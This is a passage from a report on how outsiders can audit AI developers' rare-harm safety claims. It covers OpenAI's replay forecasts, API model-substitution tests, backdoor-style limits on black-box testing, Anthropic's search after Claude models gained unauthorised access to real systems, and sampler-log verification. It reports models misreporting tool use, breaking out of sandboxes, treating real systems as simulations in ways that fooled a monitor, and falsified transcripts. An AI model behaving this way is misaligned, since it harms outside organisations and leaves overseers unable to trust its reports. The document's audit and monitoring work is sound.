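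The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The study's rates may therefore not hold for the excluded traffic.

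Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as real use or evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. The figure for conventional test suites was at least 98.9%. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a conventional suite would understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

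Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Its imitations were realistic enough that a model asked to spot the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked that access. An outsider would struggle to repeat this, since it depends on the company's own records.

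### What the forecasts got right and wrong

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of deception. The team preregistered three hypotheses by filing them publicly, along with the forecasts and the scoring rule, before it looked at the results.

The main hypothesis was that the replay would beat a very simple forecast, namely that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K bad replies among N, the loss per reply is

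−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. The replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
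| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it rose, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the system that serves users. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful replay, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, and say they have since fixed the suspected cause.

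The replay did better where rates changed a lot. Across three releases, 13 measurements of disallowed content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, and the replay predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously caused trouble, predicted 7 correctly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

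For a claim that sets an upper limit, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. To support a claim of one in ten million with a margin large enough to cover the error in the calculator hacking forecast, a developer would need a forecast of one in 210 million. This assumes that errors are no worse for rarer events, which nobody has shown.

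The second hypothesis was that the replay would also forecast rates better than the troublesome prompts. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in its inputs after seeing the outcomes and does not treat the result as confirmatory. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at or above about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. The audit found none, but this conclusion assumes that it catches every type that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1.

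### Holding a developer to a frozen forecast

Most safety figures in a model's documentation describe a completed test and are of little use to readers. A frozen forecast predicts what users will experience between two dates, so it can be publicly proved wrong. It also limits the developer's ability to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. It improved the replay software after the model's release and filed new forecasts on April 20. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. For the comparison with troublesome prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after corrections. A developer that had registered nothing could have published the 0.006 and left out the other two.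 One of the corrections concerned GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which someone had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, making the replay look better than it was.

Outsiders can also check the dates. Williams and colleagues say the March filing came before the release, but their measurement window was to open seven days after release and opened on March 12, which implies a release on March 5. A time-zone difference might explain the mismatch. The April forecasts came after the release, so outsiders have to take the team's word that it had not yet seen the outcomes.

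A larger gap is that OpenAI also produced the figures against which it checked the forecasts. The same graders labelled the replayed and the real conversations, so if they missed half of all harmful replies in both, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both were half the true rate. A developer could let an auditor write a second grader and run it on both sets of conversations. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by agreeing to let an outside research group review its internal alignment evaluations for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.

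For a low-probability claim, the prediction fixed before release might be "no harmful replies among 30 million, drawn at random from the second and third weeks after release". Grading that many replies would require about 43 times as many conversations as the team used to check GPT-5.4, which would be expensive but possible. The developer would have to publish the event definition, the sampling rule and a commitment to the grader's instructions before release.

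Replay cannot supply the evidence in advance. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the resulting bias. They add that this would still not be enough to catch failures that arise from a new model's added abilities and that old conversations do not trigger.

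### Replaying public conversations

An outsider without OpenAI's logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, graded the new replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic.

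Estimates from the WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average for the three most recent models, and 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of about 11. They were this close even though the conversations were two to three years old, about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying the conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate its users saw. Williams and colleagues found that replaying recent OpenAI traffic was more accurate, with an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat.

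The estimates were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That ratio is compatible with a threefold average error only if a few extreme misses dominate it, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The estimates were probably worse because WildChat contains few conversations in which such failures could occur, since people in 2023 did not ask a chatbot to spend an hour editing their files.

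Outsiders also rarely see the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer cannot detect uncertainty that appeared in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies through their APIs, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing misalignment, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly pick up ordinary failings, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement would mean little for rare and serious ones.

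An outsider who repeats the exercise on another company's model will not know how large the error is. OpenAI's staff could measure theirs because they had the real rates. They also ran OpenAI's models with the company's full safety system, whereas a model served through an API may have different standing instructions, tools and filters from the chatbot. A developer could help by publishing its own production rates for common categories next to the WildChat estimates, as OpenAI did. Auditors would then know roughly how far to trust the public data for that company's products.

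### The distance to one in ten million

If 100,000 replies contain no harmful event, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the claimed rate. Lowering the bound to the claimed rate takes 30 million replies without a harmful event, or 90 million to allow for a threefold mismatch between WildChat and real traffic.

The cost depends heavily on the model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded input prices between $0.05 and $5.00 per million tokens for 16 commercial models in March 2026. The table shows the cost of 30 million calls, assuming that each call sends 1,000 tokens and receives 500, and that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

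| Item | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the prompts | $1,500 | $150,000 |
| Receiving the replies | $3,750 | $375,000 |
| Having a model at the same price read every exchange | $2,250 | $225,000 |
| Total | $7,500 | $750,000 |

A model that reasons before it answers will cost more, since developers generally charge for reasoning tokens too. At 5,000 reasoning tokens per reply, the total for the most expensive model rises to about $4.5 million. The grader's reasoning and written verdicts would add to that.

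A regulator or a large insurer could afford this, but the auditor would have to make about 12 calls a second for a month, which requires the developer's permission. The auditor would also run out of prompts. If the auditor uses each of WildChat's million conversations once, the bound is 3 in a million. Replaying each one 30 times would produce 30 million replies, but from only a million distinct prompts.

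Showing that a claim is badly wrong costs much less than confirming one. If the true rate on WildChat prompts were one in 10,000, a run of 100,000 replies would contain about ten events. That run would cost a few thousand dollars even with an expensive model, provided the model does not reason at length. An API audit of affordable size can therefore catch a claim that is wrong by a factor of several hundred, but it cannot confirm that a claim is right.

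### Whether the API serves the model in the claim

These counts are useful only if the API serves the model that the developer's claim describes. A company that hosts a model may save money by substituting a cheaper one or by quantizing the weights (storing them at lower numerical precision). The developer may also update the model without telling anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference copy. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

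D = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two API replies) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each)

If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same source match at eight positions on average, while replies from different sources match at six. Then D is 8 + 8 − (2 × 6) = 4. To test whether chance could explain this result, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recompute D, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

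With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantization or watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials. It could also detect a short round of further training, even on unrelated material. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each. They found that 11 had a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as an entirely different model would.

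The test needs a trusted reference. Meta had published one, but for a closed model only the developer can supply it. The auditor could record a few hundred replies from the version that the developer tested and compare the public API with them every week. Gao and colleagues suggest the same kind of comparison for tracking an API over time. A mismatch would mean that the evidence for the low-probability claim may no longer apply. This works only if the developer supplied the right version at the start.

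A provider can cheat by using a quantized copy of the model for only some replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when only 20% of replies came from such a copy, a test comparing the API's replies with those of a reference copy did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, but that comparison also needs a reference copy, and many APIs do not return the probabilities. Comparing outputs word for word failed even with the model's random choices switched off, because differences in hardware and software changed the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, address selective cheating with queries that do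 not look like tests, but their method also requires the auditor to run an authentic copy for comparison.

Fang and colleagues test whether resellers serve the model they advertise, using only the official API as a reference. They look for obscure numerical questions that the official model answers the same way every time, whether correctly or not, since another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. They measure how often the official model departs from its own earlier answers and take a 99% upper bound on that rate. A reseller's model fails if it departs from those answers significantly more often. The method detected all 155 swaps they tried between commercial models, not counting swaps to a model in a higher price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Among 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, 7 were inconsistent with the model they advertised. One audit of GPT-6 Astra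 cost about $0.67, not counting the initial work to find the questions.

Resellers that substitute one model for another can also spoil outsiders' own research. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others. A researcher who used such a service could wrongly conclude that a developer's claim was false, or that it was true. Zhang and colleagues add that a service that passes a check once may behave differently later.

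All these tests rely on differences that show up in ordinary replies. If one version of a model gives out nerve agent instructions once in a million replies and another does so once in a hundred million, the two could look identical in a sample of 250. Fang and colleagues also assume that the official API serves the advertised model, which is reasonable when auditors suspect a reseller but not when they suspect the developer.

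### What no set of queries can settle

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that this difficulty arises whichever black-box test the auditor uses. The proof involves a safe model and a second model that gives the same replies except on certain trigger inputs, where it misbehaves. If none of the auditor's queries is a trigger, the two models produce the same transcript. The auditor must then give both the same estimate, which will be wrong for at least one.

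A trigger can be an ordinary situation that was rare in testing, not just a secret password. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Another example is a chatbot that its developer tested on few abusive messages, although some users send almost nothing else.

Let ε be the share of triggers among the test queries, δ their share in real use, and L the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With m random test queries, the auditor's average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

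(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose triggers make up one in ten million test queries but one in a thousand real ones, and every trigger causes harm. After a million queries, the bound is about 0.00023, or one in 4,400, which is more than 2,000 times the rate in the claim. To have a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger, the auditor needs about 30 million queries, the same number as in the rule for clean runs.

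The problem comes from the gap between ε and δ. Replaying recent conversations narrows this gap because the test queries then contain triggers about as often as real use does. Using WildChat conversations probably narrows the gap for ordinary chat but leaves it wide for agents, which would explain the pattern of errors that Sheahan and Carroll found.

Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, choosing each query in light of the previous answers does not improve an auditor's chance of finding a trigger. If the triggers are scattered over the possible inputs with no pattern, every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it, and m queries have at most an mε chance of finding any. A million queries would have at most a 10% chance of finding a one-in-ten-million trigger. If the model checks for triggers with a suitable cryptographic function whose key the auditor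 lacks, no feasible number of queries will reveal them.

An auditor with access to the model's internals doesn't need to find a trigger by chance, provided that they have a probe that can recognise the triggered state and a sample of real use to run it on. But Srivastava's guarantee for this approach is of little practical use at such low rates. Even with a perfect probe, it needs about 10^16 samples to ensure accuracy to within one in ten million at 95% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the proof uses a general inequality that is loose for rare events.

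Srivastava's results describe the worst models anyone could construct, and they do not imply that trained models behave this way. Real failures often have a recognisable cause, such as a topic, a language or a tool, and an auditor who suspects the right one can find them with far fewer queries. Calculator hacking, for instance, needs a browser tool and a sum to work out. A developer can help the auditor decide where to look by sharing its records of past failures, although those records won't include kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet.

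## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Developers store far more model sessions than an auditor could afford to generate through an API, and searching those records can find events too rare for any test to catch. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts (the stored text of model sessions, including any commands the model ran) for one kind of serious failure. Its published account is detailed enough to show how much such a count can prove.

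### Three searches

Anthropic began the first search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, or individual test sessions, in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By July 24, it had found three incidents.

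In each of the three incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it a connection, and it gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Two incidents were single runs, and the third consisted of four runs that reached the same organisation.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

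In an August 10 letter, 22 members of Congress asked on what basis Anthropic could say that no comparable incident remained undiscovered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had still not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing its own investigation. The set contained one run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems.

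The transcript of the January incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, so reading those runs more carefully would not have revealed it. The incident came to light because the files had to be handed over. A reviewer who works only from a developer's written report has little chance of discovering that a set of logs is missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was a review of this kind.

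Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of the agents that a model starts to help with a task. A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

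### Choosing the denominator

The published counts support several rates, which differ by a factor of millions.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One in 69 million | 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | How common are known incidents in the records Anthropic searched? |
| One in 23,500 | 6 runs in 141,006 evaluation runs | How often did cybersecurity tests with possible internet access lead to a known incident? |
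| 82% | Share of 150 simulated runs with a severely harmful action | What does Claude Mythos 5 do when placed in a similar situation? |

The first rate would comfortably meet a claim of "below one in ten million". Even the 95% upper confidence bound for seven events is about one in 37 million, if the search missed nothing and the transcripts were independent. But the denominator includes many sessions in which the event was very unlikely or impossible. Adding another 481 million transcripts of Claude doing arithmetic in a sealed environment would have halved the rate without any change in Claude's behaviour.

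The second rate uses a more relevant reference distribution, but its denominator may include runs without an open internet connection. Anthropic says only that Claude *could have* obtained internet access in those runs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) treats all 141,006 runs as having open access. If only a tenth of them did, the rate among those runs would be one in 2,350. The January incident belongs in this calculation only if the denominator also includes the missed transcripts.

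Anthropic obtained the third rate by building a simulation of a misconfigured cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5, the model in the incident that most worried the company, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

Anthropic warns against taking these percentages at face value. An automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the simulated situation was fake, so the results may not carry over to real systems. The definition of severe harm was also broader than unauthorised access and included deceiving a person.

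The three rates are compatible because the overall rate depends on two things:

P(incident) = P(dangerous setting) × P(incident, given that setting)

A low figure on the left can mean that the model behaves well or that the setting is rare. Suppose the true rate in a misconfigured environment is 8%, about a tenth of what the simulation found for Mythos 5. A company that ran 1,000 sessions there should expect about 80 incidents, but it would expect only 0.000015 if it relied on the rate from the 481 million transcripts.

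An auditor would therefore want to know how many times Anthropic ran the four exercises with the connection open, and what happened each time. That count would be the denominator that best reflects how the models behave in the real setting. It should be separate for each model, since the seven runs involved four models and only one run involved Mythos 5. Pooling the models can hide a newer model's bad behaviour among many sessions with its predecessors.

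The transcripts are not independent evidence about the test environments. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and four of the seven runs were repetitions of one exercise. The sample size for estimating how often a partner leaves a test environment connected to the internet is the number of environments, not the number of sessions the developer ran in them.

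The count also depends on what qualifies as an event. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various misconfigurations in their test environments, but had not compromised any system outside them. Including those cases would raise the count above seven.

### What the filter could have missed

The first-stage filter passed only 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude. The second stage never saw the other 472 million, so it could not correct any mistakes the filter made there. If the first stage catches a share s₁ of all incidents and the second stage catches a share s₂ of those it receives, then

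incidents found ≈ true number × s₁ × s₂

If s₁ is 50% and s₂ is 90%, four discoveries imply about nine incidents, five of them undetected. The overall rate would still be tiny, at about nine in 481 million. The greater danger is that the filter misses an entire type of incident. For example, a transcript that left out the results of the model's commands might contain no web address even though the model had reached the internet.

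The search found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance. But a filter that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Those four were also an easy test, because Anthropic designed the search after learning about them.

Reading a random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts could reveal common errors in the filter, but the sample would be far too small to confirm that no other serious incident exists. If an auditor read a million of them and found no incidents, the 95% upper confidence bound would still be about 1,400 incidents among the 472 million.

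The second stage also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which also uses a Claude model to read transcripts, on the first three incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, where it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

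The search of 481 million transcripts found this incident, so its second stage did better than the monitor, at least on a case its designers already knew about. The test still shows that a grader's misses can be concentrated in the worst cases. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, because it can also remove evidence the grader needs, such as signs of concealed uncertainty. A developer could run the grader with and without the reasoning and have people read the transcripts where the results differ.

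Even a perfect search would have covered only one kind of event. A filter for internet access is poorly suited to finding a model that damages files inside its own test environment, so the result cannot support a claim about harmful actions in general.

### What a transcript shows about intent

Transcripts are better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude had called the real internet a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

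In one experiment, researchers took the results of the commands Mythos 5 had run during its incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original session, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, though it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

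A claim that a model *knowingly* attacks real systems less than once in ten million sessions would be very hard to check from stored records, because graders could agree on every action in a transcript and still disagree about whether the model acted knowingly. A definition based on actions, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, is much easier to audit.

### When the filter is off

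Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a different gap, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company has classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic.

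The filter was not running on these platforms during those eleven months, so a count of recorded flags would have been zero. Someone who did not know about the setting could have correctly applied the rule for clean runs to 133 million exchanges and reported a rate below one in 44 million, with 95% confidence.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them later. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from testers' attempts to provoke harmful answers, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the testers' transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

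This is fairly good evidence that obvious misuse was rare, but the exclusions weaken it. According to the risk report, a malicious person could probably have got a job as one of those testers before April 2026. That person's transcripts would have been in the group of 378, of which staff read only 30. If none of the 30 showed misuse, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still contain it, at 95% confidence. A search of people's messages might also miss an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

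Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February risk report did not cover the feedback platforms, so the company retroactively changed its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the separate rating for misalignment also rose from "very low" to "low", but as a new assessment in August.

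The retroactive change is a useful precedent. The February models had not changed by August, but the evidence for the original rating had turned out to be incomplete. A developer that publishes a low-probability claim could likewise commit to reissuing it with a new number whenever it finds a source of traffic that the original count left out.

### What an auditor should ask for

Auditors should first request an inventory of every system that can send a prompt to the model. For each system, the developer should list the dates of operation, what the logs contain, how long it keeps them, and which filters run on the traffic. Both of Anthropic's gaps involved sources that an earlier search or risk assessment had left out. The inventory should also cover outside partners, since they may hold records the developer lacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that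 Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, and Anthropic's four incidents do not include that case.

An auditor can test the inventory against records the developer keeps for other purposes. Billing systems count the tokens customers use, and computing records show how long the developer's machines ran each model. Suppose those records show that a model produced ten trillion tokens in a month, but the transcripts contain only 9.5 trillion. If the average transcript has 10,000 tokens, about 50 million transcripts are missing. The auditor can then ask which system produced them.

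This comparison would reveal a missing platform but wouldn't detect the deletion of a few files. The seven runs that Anthropic found make up about 0.0000015% of the transcripts it searched. Removing all seven would hardly affect the total number of tokens, even though each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The developer can make deletions detectable by numbering the transcripts and publishing a commitment to each batch as the system writes it. An auditor who later receives the batch can then check that no number is missing.

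A commitment cannot show that the original record was accurate. METR (2026) found falsified agent transcripts during its August investigation at OpenAI. Auditors should therefore ask to compare the record with a second one that the model cannot write to, such as network logs kept outside the test environment. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs for the evaluations in which the incidents occurred, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

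The auditor also needs to measure how much the filters miss. It can write artificial transcripts that contain the event and mix them with the real ones before the first stage, without telling the people who run the search which are artificial. If the search finds all 59 planted transcripts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires planting about 300 and finding them all. The planted transcripts should vary in language, length and type of task, and some should include reasoning that explains the harm away.

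Planted cases can also test coverage if the auditor sends some through every system in the inventory. A few test messages written to trigger the biological classifiers, sent through Anthropic's feedback platforms in May 2025, would have shown that nothing was blocking or recording them.

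## Re-running outputs from seeds and sampler logs

A developer can still alter a log before committing to it. Suppose it finds three harmful replies in a run of 30 million and replaces them with refusals. An auditor who reads all 30 million records will find nothing wrong. Re-running the model can expose the edit. If the log contains everything that determined each output, anyone with access to the weights can feed in the same inputs and check whether the model produces the same text.

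### From a seed to a token

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks one token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software does this by the Gumbel-max method. The sampler uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, multiplies that number by the temperature (a setting that makes outputs more or less varied), and adds the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total.

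| Token | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| No | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Maybe | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With this seed the sampler picks "No". Over many seeds it would pick "Yes" 67% of the time, "No" 24% and "Maybe" 9%, which are the probabilities the model assigns. The sampler then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next step. Since the seed determines all the random numbers, the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should always give the same output.

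Sampler settings matter more for rare events than for ordinary ones, because many samplers discard unlikely tokens before they draw. For example, a sampler with top-p set to 0.95, a common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a harmful reply has to begin with a one-in-a-million token, a model tested with this setting will never produce it, but a customer who turns the setting off might get it.

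### A protocol for a run that others can replay

A test run that an auditor can replay needs six steps.

1. The developer commits to the weights, the serving software and its settings, the ordered list of prompts, the grader and the number of outputs. It registers this commitment under a name agreed with the auditor.
2. A public source of randomness then supplies a master seed. The developer computes the seed for each output by hashing the master seed together with the output's number.
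3. The developer generates and grades every output and writes a sampler log.
4. The developer commits to the log, record by record.
5. A later value from the public source picks the records to check.
6. The developer opens those records, and someone with access to the weights re-runs and re-grades them. A record that the developer cannot produce counts as false.

Drand is a suitable source of randomness. It is a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds, and nobody can predict or steer the values unless a threshold number of operators collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand in a protocol called NoCherry. A data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers, which refuse any commitment that arrives too late. The value that drand publishes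 two rounds later determines which items the data holder must reveal. The choice is unbiased as long as fewer than the threshold number of drand operators collude and at least one of the required servers is honest.

NoCherry covers the fifth step, and the same mechanism could supply the master seed for the second step. Committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds and 67 bytes per item, so if both grow in proportion, 30 million records would take about a minute and two gigabytes. But Karamuk and colleagues stress that the guarantees apply only to the set of items the holder committed to. They don't establish whether the prompts resemble real use.

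The developer and the auditor could also draw the seed together. Each picks a random number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers, and a hash of the two becomes the seed. The commitments prevent whoever reveals last from choosing the result. A party that dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

If the random value is computed from the participants' commitments, the last participant to post may be able to manipulate it. If it can see the others' commitments, it can try many versions of its own and post the one that gives the result it likes best. *VeriLLM* (2025) computes the value this way, from a hash of all the commitments once everyone has posted. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how fast such a search can go in a related system, where a random draw decides which parts of a model's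 computation the operator must prove. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, which allows 4,800 attempts a minute. They conclude that the random value has to come from outside and that each request needs exactly one registered commitment.

### Why the developer must not choose the seed

If the true rate of harmful outputs is one in ten million, a run of 30 million outputs has about a 5% chance of containing none. A developer that tries 20 master seeds has about a 64% chance of getting at least one such run, because 1 − 0.95^20 is about 0.64. With 45 seeds the chance is about 90%. Every record in the published run would replay correctly, because the model did produce it.

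The developer could abandon each run at the first harmful output, and would then need about 190 million outputs on average to get a clean run of 30 million. At the API prices used earlier for 30 million calls, those outputs would cost roughly $48,000 to $4.8 million, and a developer pays less than its customers do.

Choosing the seeds one record at a time takes far less computation. A run of 30 million should contain about three harmful outputs, and the developer could redraw only those three. The protocol prevents this by deriving each seed from the master seed and the output's number.

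The order of the steps also matters, because a developer that knows the master seed before it fixes the prompts can generate the outputs in private, see which prompts go wrong, and drop them or move them elsewhere in the list to get different seeds. A tiny change to the weights would have a similar effect.

Even with a public seed, the developer could register 20 commitments with the prompts in 20 different orders, run them all, and show the auditor only the run with the fewest bad outputs. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much the equivalent trick helps someone hide bad items from a random sample. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the holder must reveal a random 100, the chance of escaping detection is 35% with one attempt and 88% with five hidden attempts.

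The proposed remedy is to use an agreed name for the commitment. Each server accepts only one commitment per name, and the auditor asks the servers directly which one they hold. If the developer then fails to deliver a complete result, the audit fails, so a server fault can cause even an honest developer to fail. The remedy doesn't protect an auditor who accepts results under any name the developer chooses.

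### Why the same seed can give different text

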